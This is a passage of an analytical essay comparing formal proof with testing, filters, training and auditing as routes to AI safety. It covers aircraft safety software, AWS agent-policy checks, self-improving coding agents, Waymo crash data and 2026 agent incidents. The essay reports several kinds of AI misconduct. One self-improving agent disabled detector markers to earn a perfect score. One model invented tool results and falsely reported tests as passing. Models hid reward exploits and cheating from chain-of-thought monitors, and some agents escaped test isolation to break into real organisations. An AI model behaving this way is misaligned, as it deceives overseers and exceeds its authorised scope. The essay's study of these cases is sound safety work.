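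The US Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop it, counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, the latest in July 2020. For the F-22, Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the software with three saves, while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, considers only one definite. Saves are hard to count partly because someone has to judge what the pilot would have done without the system.

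The designers worried a great deal about false alarms. Their priorities, in order, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

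In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the 3/N rule, this puts the failure rate under test conditions below about one in 560. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98%. A system that failed in 2% of recoveries would almost never make 1,670 in a row, so the two figures must measure different things. Neither figure shows how often the system pulls up needlessly in ordinary service.

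Hobbs and colleagues describe the recovery manoeuvre as verified in advance. Using a single fixed manoeuvre made verification easier and helped pilots understand the system. But a timely recovery also depends on the terrain map, the navigation sensors and the prediction of the aircraft's path. Engineers based much of their confidence on flight tests and on monitors that prevent the system from acting on faulty data. The saves are therefore good evidence for the Simplex design, but much weaker evidence for machine-checked proof.

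Auto GCAS also has an easier job than a filter around an untrusted AI would have, because pilots want to avoid hitting the ground. It is therefore reasonable to let them switch the system off, and having that option made them trust it more. An AI with bad goals would want to switch off its filter so that it could take the actions the filter blocks.

### Checked rules in commercial AI services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells two products that apply formal logic to language models. One, which became generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026), checks agents' actions in a gateway between the agent and its tools, outside the agent's own code. AWS says that the gateway blocks every request by default and that companies write rules to allow particular ones.

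For example, a company might let its agent pay logged-in customers refunds of up to $500. The gateway will refuse a $600 refund even if a hidden instruction in an email has convinced the agent that the customer deserves it. The company can write these rules in plain English, and the service translates them into Cedar, a language for access rules. According to AWS, the service then uses automated reasoning to check for rules that are too permissive, too strict or impossible to satisfy.

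That analysis covers the rules, not the agent, and someone still has to confirm that the translation means what the company intended. The rules also apply only to requests that go through the gateway. An access rule can allow an email tool without detecting that a particular email contains a customer's medical record. In June 2026, AWS added real-time checks for hidden instructions and leaks of sensitive data (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026).

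The other product, Automated Reasoning checks, examines a model's answers. A language model translates each answer into logical statements, and software compares them with a formal version of the company's policy. The translation can introduce errors even if the logic is exact. AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). This is the vendor's own best-case figure. Even at 99%, a service that checks 10,000 answers a day would misjudge about 100 of them.

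AWS's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, is more cautious than the announcement. The checks report problems but do not block anything, so each application must handle bad answers itself. They also cover only what the policy has variables for. In AWS's example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim permission to submit homework late. The check may accept the claim as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

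### Harm through permitted actions

Filters work best when engineers can list the possible states and the forbidden outcomes, know how each action can change the state, and have a fallback that is safe in every allowed state. The tank meets all these conditions. Aircraft nearly meet them, but their fallback has exceptions. Auto GCAS does not pull up during landing or mid-air refuelling, because the recovery could be dangerous. Rules can also conflict. For example, an aircraft that climbs to avoid the ground may enter forbidden airspace.

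For an AI that does many kinds of work among people, nobody can list all the states or specify every harmful outcome. Guaranteed Safe AI faces the same specification problem. Engineers can still filter the AI's narrower actions, such as by limiting how much money it spends, which files it changes and how hard a robot pushes. These limits would remain useful however intelligent the AI became, as long as it could not tamper with the filter or act through another channel.

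The best reason to expect filters to remain useful as AI improves is that greater intelligence does not add actions to the permitted list. If the model of the tank is right, neither a random controller nor a superintelligent one can make it overflow. A more capable agent might also find it easier to finish its work within the rules, so the filter would reduce its performance less.

But a more capable system can find more uses for the actions a filter allows. In the small tank, a controller can wear out the valve by opening and closing it too often, without breaking any rule about the water level. Alshiekh and colleagues prevented this with their three-second rule, but only because they knew that valves wear out. An agent with a $500 limit on each refund could pay the same customer $300 twice. If the company then limited the daily total per account, the agent could divide the money between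 several accounts. The tank controller could even send messages. At level 2 it may either open or close the valve, so it could use each choice to signal a one or a zero to anyone watching.

Designers can add a rule for each problem they foresee, but a capable system may be able to search through far more combinations of permitted actions than they can. It could find a harmful combination without being hostile, because training rewards whatever gets the task done. The small models that Sah and Sah tested already got past identity checks by inventing identifiers. Ruling out such harm completely requires proving that every possible sequence of permitted actions is harmless. This is easy for a tank with four levels, but for an AI that can write to people, the proof would have to cover everything they might do after reading its messages.

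A far more capable system could therefore probably cause serious harm through permitted actions if its permissions were broad, and it might do so if its goals were bad. Very narrow permissions would make the system much less dangerous, but also much less useful. The existing trials don't show how quickly the danger grows with capability, because they involve simple learners and agents far weaker than the ones that cause the concern. Hobbs and colleagues think a filter should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

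A filter can also check some self-modifications. It could treat every change to the AI's program as an action and refuse any change that would alter the filter or give the AI a new way to bypass it. Engineers can specify those conditions fairly precisely, at least for a computer whose connections they control. This would provide much of what Muehlhauser had in mind when he suggested verifying only the top layer of control. But Fallenstein wanted assurance that an AI's successor would still have good goals, and this filter would accept a successor with worse goals as long as the filter stayed intact.

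## Self-improving programs that test changes instead of proving them

A safety filter can block changes to itself, but a self-improving program also needs a rule for deciding which other changes to keep. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, makes a change only after proving it is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers have built and run, tests each change on programming tasks.

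### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that starts with two programs. One acts in the world, perhaps badly, and the other searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and its utility function, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The machine then repeats the following steps.

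1. The proof searcher runs many short programs that generate proofs, giving the most time to those it considers most promising.
2. Each of these programs can also write a candidate change, which may rewrite any part of the machine's software.
3. The searcher checks whether the proof ends with a particular theorem: expected utility is higher if the machine makes the change now than if it keeps searching.
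4. If so, the machine makes the change, even if that replaces the proof searcher.

"Keeps searching" in step 3 includes every better change that the machine might find later. An accepted change is therefore better than waiting for any of them, given the axioms and the utility function. Schmidhuber uses the same point to answer the worry that a later change might be destructive. The utility of a change already includes the effects of all the changes that follow from it. But this also makes the theorem hard to prove, because the machine has to reason about what its successor will prove and so may run into Löb's theorem.

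Some of the proofs would be easy. If a change doubles the speed of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to make, the machine can prove the change is worthwhile without calculating either utility. The machine may also change its utility function if the new one is provably better according to the old one. This protects the original goals, whether or not they are good. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine gets the most reward by triggering a pleasure centre as fast as possible, so it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

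According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to build such a system until language-model agents arrived. One reason is that the search can take too long. Schmidhuber's method takes at most a constant multiple of the time the right proof-generating program needs, but the constant can be enormous. For a program of 25 instructions, each drawn from 16 equally likely options, it is about 16^25, or 10^30. The machine could speed up its own search, but only after finding a first proof.

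The theorem itself is the other obstacle. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on the task and on how developers trained the agent's language model. *Statistical Gödel Machines* points out that uncertainty does not rule out proofs, since the axioms can include probabilities. The difficulty is adequately modeling a complex learning system and then finding the proof.

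This counts against proof only when the theorem is very demanding. A Gödel machine must prove that a change increases the total reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime. Amin's interpreter requires only a proof that earlier programs still give the same results, which computers can already check. Proving that a change preserves an AI's goals could be closer to either case, depending on how the AI represents those goals.

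### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber had earlier built programs that periodically undid any self-modification that had not led to faster reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but researchers went back to measuring whether changes helped once language models could write code.

Zhang and colleagues built a system that improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and Python code that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent can rewrite the Python code, but the model never changes. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting a whole file.

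1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. A second language model reads the record of the parent's attempt at a task and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent adds the improvement to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents attempt another 140 on the harder benchmark.
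5. The archive keeps every new agent that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later change may build on it.

The first agent solved 20% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ones a programmer might make, such as letting the agent edit part of a file or having it try a task several times and choose the best answer.

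The table compares the system with simpler versions. Its Polyglot scores come from a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

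Some of the improvement carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The best Polyglot agent had a much smaller lead with the same model, solving 36.8% compared with the first agent's 35.6%.

These experiments are good evidence that a program can become more capable by changing its own code without proofs. Fallenstein had not denied this, but was concerned with whether the program's goals would survive the changes, which the benchmarks did not measure. Nobody retrained the language model, so any goals in it stayed the same.

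### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its working text became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result instead of running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect when the model imitated a tool call, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the call was an imitation. Each agent's score was its average over three tasks, with a maximum of 2 points.

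In a run of 150 rounds, one agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it had stopped adding the markers that the detector looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could then go on inventing results undetected. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming was more common when the agents could see the code.

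They also checked the main experiments for cheating, because the model that proposes improvements can see the tests used for scoring. They found no sign that any agent had stored the answers.

The case shows that a change can pass a check by disabling what the check measures. A formal proof would have had the same weakness if its specification mentioned only the markers in the model's text. To rule this out, the specification would also have had to require the agent to keep adding the markers. The case does not show that an agent's goals changed, since selecting for a high score is enough to explain it.

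### Later versions

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the procedure that proposes improvements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made it editable and ran the system for 100 rounds on two other kinds of task. The score for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 0.71, partly because the first agent had not given its answers in the required format. The score for designing rewards for a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The scores reached only 0 and 0.21 when the first agent's improvement procedure stayed fixed.

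An improvement procedure developed on those tasks also helped produce agents that grade olympiad mathematics, a subject it had never been used for. This is some evidence that a program can get better at improving programs. The paper does not claim that the improvement speeds itself up or continues without limit.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real program can only estimate it from the descendants it has tested, so the theorem does not give the program a Gödel machine's guarantee.

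*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system in which the evaluator can change too, but only between stages of a run. In one experiment, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of AI-written papers, up from 21.8%. The system can also use papers that got past an old reviewer to train a stricter one. This may prevent some gaming, but a mistake in a new evaluator would affect every choice made with it.

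### A limit on the total risk

Benchmark scores alone do not limit the chance that a program will ever keep a bad change. *Statistical Gödel Machines* does so by dividing a total allowance for error, δ, between successive tests. For example, test number k may have an error probability of at most

δ/(k(k + 1)).

If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the shares never add up to more than δ, so the chance of ever wrongly accepting a change stays below δ, even if the errors are related.

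Evidence is less scarce here than for rare disasters. If a change raises the average score by one percentage point, then by the paper's formula, about 270,000 paired comparisons are enough to give the system a 95% chance of accepting it on the first test, and 1.4 million on the billionth. But the guarantee covers only the average and, according to the paper, does not bound catastrophic losses. A change that improves one answer in a hundred and causes a disaster once in a million uses would probably pass.

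The limit also depends on several assumptions:

- The system chooses the candidate before it draws the test data, and the data fairly represent the conditions in which the score is supposed to hold.
- Every test uses up its share of the allowance, even if the candidate fails, and restarting the program does not reset the count.
- The version that the system installs is the one it tested.
- No change can alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the allowance.

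Concluding that the system never gets worse also requires the score to mean the same thing throughout. These assumptions are reasonable for an image classifier with a fixed set of photographs, but much harder to justify for an AI that keeps acquiring new abilities and using them in new places.

In one simulation, a program that relied on quick screening kept at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 series, each with 40 rounds. With the statistical limit, the program never kept such a change, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate for each change did equally well, so the result supports careful testing more than it supports dividing the allowance.

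The researchers also tried the method on a real image classifier, but with only two proposed changes. The system accepted the first, which raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in 25,000 comparisons. The second had scored 0.4 points higher during development but showed no gain in the final test, so the system rejected it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used far too few tasks to certify gains this small. With 60 tasks, one of the paper's simpler tests would accept a first change only if the measured gain exceeded 35 percentage points, which is more than the total gain from the SWE-bench run. More sensitive tests exist. But the paper also proves that if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from each new test can be, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, so a system this cautious would eventually stop improving.

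If a looser rule only requires each update to be "not much worse" than an approved version, small losses can add up. Feng and colleagues studied this problem in software for medical predictions in 2021 and called it bio-creep. Twenty updates that each lose half a percentage point might all pass, but together they would lose ten points. An AI's goals could drift in the same way.

### The 2013 premises in practice

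Fallenstein imagined perhaps billions of changes, but the coding agents and their successors went through only 80 to 150 rounds in the runs described here. If each of 80 changes could ruin an AI's goals, a 99% chance of avoiding this would require a risk of no more than one in 8,000 per change. Testers would need about 24,000 trials without a failure for each change, whereas Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave each agent at most 200 tasks. At the pace and cost of their experiments, a billion changes would take 480,000 years and cost $275 billion. A future AI could make smaller changes much faster, so these figures do not refute Fallenstein's premise, but none of the experiments here comes close to testing it.

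The failures were not independent. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, so roughly 39 of 80 changes destroyed an ability the agent needed to continue. When the first agent made all the changes, only 32.5% could, so the risk depended partly on which agent made the change. All the agents also used the same language model to make changes and probably shared its blind spots.

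Most failures were easy to undo because the system discarded broken agents and went back to the archive. The version without an archive also discarded agents that could not edit code, but it had to keep building on mediocre ones and gained only three percentage points on SWE-bench. However, someone has to notice a bad change before it can be undone. An automatic rule based on the score would have kept the agent that deleted the markers and rejected the one that had partly solved the problem. The researchers could inspect the code for 150 changes, but doing so for a billion would be impractical.

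None of these coding agents retrained its own language model, which would be a more direct way to change its goals. AI companies do use existing models to help train new ones, but they produce only a handful of large generations, and people still decide what to train and release. With so few changes, testers could feasibly show that each one's risk is small enough, if they could recognise a bad change in goals. That is a much easier target than Fallenstein's. However, one new generation can change an agent far more than 80 edits to its tools, and success under human supervision is little evidence about what would happen over a long series of unsupervised changes.

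Designs that replace proof with testing also need some part that the system cannot change. A Gödel machine can leave all its software open to change because a proof must justify each rewrite. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents cannot change how they are evaluated or how parents are chosen, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* requires a protected layer for its tests and records. The code that enforces this protection can be fairly small, and engineers can specify precisely that no candidate may overwrite the test data or reset the allowance. Designers who give up on proving that changes are improvements would therefore still have good reason to verify the code that protects the tests.

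## Whether learned systems can be made safe without proofs

Every agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine used the same language model, so that model's safety depended on how its developers had trained it, and nobody had proved anything about it. If training, testing and supervision can make such systems safe enough, a Friendly AI may not need components that perform logical reasoning.

Steinhardt and Dario Amodei discussed this possibility with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on 27 October 2013. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting to question MIRI's strategy. The edited transcript is *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that grew out of GiveWell. Everyone present approved MIRI's (2014) published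 summary of the disagreements.

### The 2013 conversation

Amodei's example was a program that learns to classify images in a way nobody can follow in detail. He doubted that an AI containing such a program would necessarily be dangerous. The AI might act on mistaken beliefs about what it sees, but it could also learn the program's limitations. He asked Yudkowsky whether he would put a vision system sold by Google into a Friendly AI.

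Yudkowsky said he would basically accept a learned system without proofs if people understood the learning algorithm and only its parameters came from data. He thought that parts which supply beliefs need less rigour than parts which choose actions. He worried most about parts that direct self-modification, because a mistake there could change the AI's purpose permanently. He did not object to the machine learning of the time, but he would worry much more about the same algorithms running on a computer the size of the moon.

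His reason was that wrong beliefs get noticed. An AI that thinks objects fall upwards makes bad predictions, and the parts of it that still work can correct the error. But if a tenth of its goals change, no observation contradicts the new ones, so the AI has no evidence that anything is wrong, even though the rest of its goals are unchanged.

Steinhardt thought statistical methods could be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only as far as its conditions held. After 1,000 independent draws from a barrel without a failure, he would happily trust the next draw from the same barrel. But he compared what he called a context change to drawing from a different barrel. This happens when an AI that behaved well 10,000 times in simulation acts in the real world, or when an AI becomes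 far more intelligent than it was during the tests.

An AI might learn to make people happy because that is its only way to make them smile. Later it gains the power to produce smiling faces directly, and it covers the world with them. Its tests were accurate and its goal never changed, but its programmers had misunderstood the goal. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. They argued that the world changes all the time, so an AI with such a crude design would fail long before it became dangerous. Amodei suggested that the AIs that work might also tend to be the safe ones. Yudkowsky replied that working is necessary for an AI to be safe but not sufficient.

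Today's language models can explain the difference between happiness and a smile as well as most people, which is roughly what Steinhardt and Amodei expected of any capable system. But Yudkowsky argued that an AI can understand what people want and still pursue something else. The coding agent that got a perfect score by removing the detector's markers is a small example, since its instructions told it to leave the markers alone.

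Yudkowsky also wanted less logic than his critics supposed. He said that first-order logic, the standard language of formal proof, suits transistors but not the world outside the computer. The AI would reason about that world with probabilities and prove theorems only about its own reasoning. He doubted that even this was fully possible, but hoped for a proof that self-modifications would not each add an independent chance of error. He added that Löb's theorem might not be an obstacle to a real AI. MIRI worked on the problem largely because it was precise enough for others to work on.

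Yudkowsky wanted a self-modifying agent that would keep its off switch and let people use it. Steinhardt, who advocated statistical methods, proposed a formal guarantee for a program that reads an input every thousand instructions and stops if the input is 1. He was sure that researchers in program verification had solved something similar. Yudkowsky objected that this guarantee would cover the machine but not the agent running on it. An agent that wants to build a tall stack of red blocks will build a shorter one if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to put its hand in front of the switch or to build another machine without one.

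Much of the disagreement was about whether people could see what an AI was thinking. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that designs a protein factory to cure malaria and includes a second AI in the plans, labelled as something that makes the factory more efficient. Amodei expected that tools for inspecting the first AI's predictions would reveal the second AI. Yudkowsky feared that the explanation would be too long for anyone to follow, but he said Friendly AI would be much easier than he expected if an AI's concepts proved easy to read. Amodei called this question the "linchpin" of the debate, but nobody at the meeting had evidence to settle it.

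### Dewey's estimate and the replies

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed MIRI's research on highly reliable agent design. This research sought a complete and principled theory of how an agent should reason and make decisions, including how it should reason about more powerful successors. Dewey thought there was about a 10% chance that a mature version of this work would significantly help people build safe advanced AI.

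He doubted that the theory would apply to the AI systems people were likely to build, because he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system, and few AI researchers supported the work. These doubts brought his estimate down to about 20%. He then halved it to about 10% because he thought another approach would probably work better.

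That approach was to train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people would endorse. The AI would only need to model human judgement well enough to predict that people would object to being killed and to recognise that it should ask when unsure. Dewey also hoped that training could make AI systems cautious in unfamiliar situations. The plan somewhat resembles a proof, with human approval replacing the rules of logic, but people can approve a bad step, which a proof checker should reject.

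Nate Soares replied for MIRI that he did not expect the code of an advanced AI to be free of bugs or "literally proven-safe". He wanted basic theory because some early design decisions are hard to reverse. He compared such decisions to the way the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, a small choice from the early 1970s that still causes security holes. Another participant thought it was too soon to prefer learning from people, since far fewer critics had examined that approach, and asked how an AI limited to methods its supervisors approve of could compete with one without that limit. Paul Christiano, whose ideas had influenced Dewey, answered that MIRI's approach would run into many of the same problems as his own.

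Dewey's 10% estimate was about a research programme, not about how useful proof will be. Engineers can verify a safety filter without a theory of ideal reasoning. Dewey also thought MIRI's work deserved some funding because few others would do it and he might be wrong.

MIRI has since turned mainly to policy and public outreach. In a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, a reader who welcomed the change argued that technical research could not keep up with AI's capabilities, so those capabilities had to advance more slowly. That argument is about time and is no reason to think that trained systems are safe without proofs. Amodei moved closer to Yudkowsky's view of opaque systems. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he called it unacceptable for people to know so little about how powerful AI works, and said Anthropic aimed by 2027 to be able to detect most problems in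 a model by looking inside it.

### Driverless cars

People can now compare a largely learned system with human performance on one narrow task, driving, over a very long record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries.

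Waymo publishes more detailed figures for the first 220.6 million of those miles. The values in the table's last column come from a standard method for counts of rare events, with the human rate taken as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | 82% | 77–86% |
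| Injured pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 56 | 9 | 84% | 70–93% |
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 83–99% |

The last interval is wide because it is based on only three crashes, but even its lower end is a large improvement. These intervals account only for chance variation, so the comparison could still be unfair.

Waymo compares its cars with ordinary traffic in the counties where they operate. It uses police records for passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts every crash regardless of fault. Because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, Waymo also raises the human injury rate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%, so Waymo's cars would still have the lower rate. The cars drive in almost no snow, and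 Waymo cannot yet adjust for the time of day.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American insurers, did its own study of about 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to the company's own figure, but its overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the study supports Waymo's newer results but does not verify them, because it covers older and far fewer miles.

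Critics have also questioned what the comparison measures. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites the objection that the human group includes old cars and distracted drivers, so some of the advantage may come from good sensors and automatic braking. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that combined statistics can understate unusual failures. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. According to *Data*, an Arizona newspaper article, the company stopped using freeways in several cities in May 2026 because it needed to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Yudkowsky would call a construction site a context change, and the company could respond to this one by keeping its cars away from it.

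Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to judge its death rate separately. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate Waymo's whole distance would produce about three. By the 3/N rule, the company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. It does not have such a record. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. The data are even less useful for judging the risk of failures that might happen once in billions of miles, such as a faulty software update that affects thousands of cars at once.

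A proof about Waymo's software would not have saved the motorcyclist. Of the 156 injury crashes in the table, 73 were rear-end collisions. A verified filter can make a car keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead if its sensors and brakes work as modelled, but it cannot make the driver behind do the same. A filter might have prevented some of the other crashes, though the published totals do not show how many.

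Waymo's cars are good evidence that engineers can make a learned system much safer than human drivers without first proving it safe. Waymo's safety reports describe separate backup systems for avoiding collisions, so the cars are not evidence that learning alone is enough. The conditions are also unusually favourable, because a crash is easy to recognise, engineers can learn from it, and the cars do not modify themselves. Waymo's rate of 0.7 injury crashes per million miles is excellent for traffic, but an AI with a similar chance of ruining its goals at each self-modification, about 0.7 in a million, would almost certainly do so within a billion changes.

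### Training and auditing general models

General models have no equivalent of miles driven. Their developers have to decide what counts as bad behaviour and then create situations in which it might occur.

Training can make such behaviour much rarer. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to consider, before acting, a short set of rules against secretly breaking instructions. In a wide range of new test situations, the rate of secret violations fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. But at 0.4%, a model that faced 1,000 independent situations like those in the tests would still break the rules about four times.

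The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that the models behaved better when their written reasoning mentioned this than when it did not. Anthropic had the same difficulty with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often remarked that it was probably being tested, according to its system card (the developer's report on a model's abilities and tests). This is a form of Yudkowsky's context change that the 2013 participants did not discuss, in which the system itself can distinguish testing from real use.

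Audits try to find problems that ordinary tests miss. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, with methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. This partly supports Amodei's hope that people will be able to inspect an AI's thinking. However, the researchers knew there was something to find, and a team that finds nothing in an ordinary model cannot tell whether it has missed something.

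In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for ways to correct bad behaviour in models, had mitigated all ten targeted failures. If such results hold up, they weaken the case that only proof can keep pace with rapidly improving AI, because better AI can also speed up the search for remedies. But mitigated failures can still occur, and the targets include only failures that somebody has thought of. The agents themselves are also untrusted, and people accept the remedies they suggest on the basis of tests.

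A proof-based component would have been little help with most of these problems, because nobody has a formula for a hidden goal or a misleading answer, and the models are far too large for current verification tools. Training and auditing are the only methods that now work at all for making general models behave well across a broad range of situations.

### The incidents of 2026

The same methods did not stop several models from going beyond what people had authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought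 the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent bypassed a restriction on its internet access during training. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

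In the first three cases, a verified barrier could plausibly have prevented the harm. "No program in this test can send data to the outside world" is a short specification that does not mention goals or human values, and a checker could refuse to start a test until the network met it. The record of seL4 is a reason for caution, because a barrier can leak through a channel that the model of the machine omits, and an agent that is good at hacking may find that channel. Correct configuration might also have been enough without any proof. The incidents therefore suggest that proof would be useful for containing AI, but they do not show that it is necessary.

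GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case. A filter could have blocked any action outside a fixed list of permissions, but when somebody asks an agent to repair a program, the scope of the task depends partly on what that person would mind, which nobody can write down completely. A filter also doesn't change the model's inclinations. Testing revealed the problem before the public could use the model, which is a success for the methods Steinhardt defended. OpenAI could still cancel the release at that point, whereas nobody could have undone the attack on Hugging Face.

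These events count against the suggestion that AIs that work well will also tend to be safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were competent enough to organise themselves in large numbers, and they used that competence to do something nobody had asked for. However, none of the events shows a model's goals changing through self-modification, which is the failure Fallenstein feared.

### Whether written-out reasoning is a logical component

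A language model's chain of thought might seem to fit the second half of Fallenstein's phrase, "something that looks very much like it", even though no proof checker verifies the steps. Whether it does fit depends partly on whether the model reaches its answer through those written steps.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured a particular answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning would include the hint. The written reasoning included it in only 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In another experiment, models learned to exploit errors in how their answers were scored. They did so almost every time, but in most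 settings their written reasoning included this in fewer than 2% of cases.

These models are more than a year old, so the figures may not hold for newer ones. The written reasoning can also be very informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor caught much more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned to cheat without mentioning its intentions. Developers who use the reasoning to catch bad behaviour therefore have to be careful not to train the model to leave its intentions out.

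People read a model's written reasoning as evidence of what the model intends, but it is good evidence only if the model reasons that way. A formal proof does not have this weakness, because the motives of whatever suggested it do not affect its validity.

A model can act for reasons it has not written down, so its written reasoning is not a logical component in the sense Fallenstein's argument requires. Even when a model writes proofs in Lean, the logical component is the checker, together with the rule that the system must obey the checker's result.

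### Safety cases

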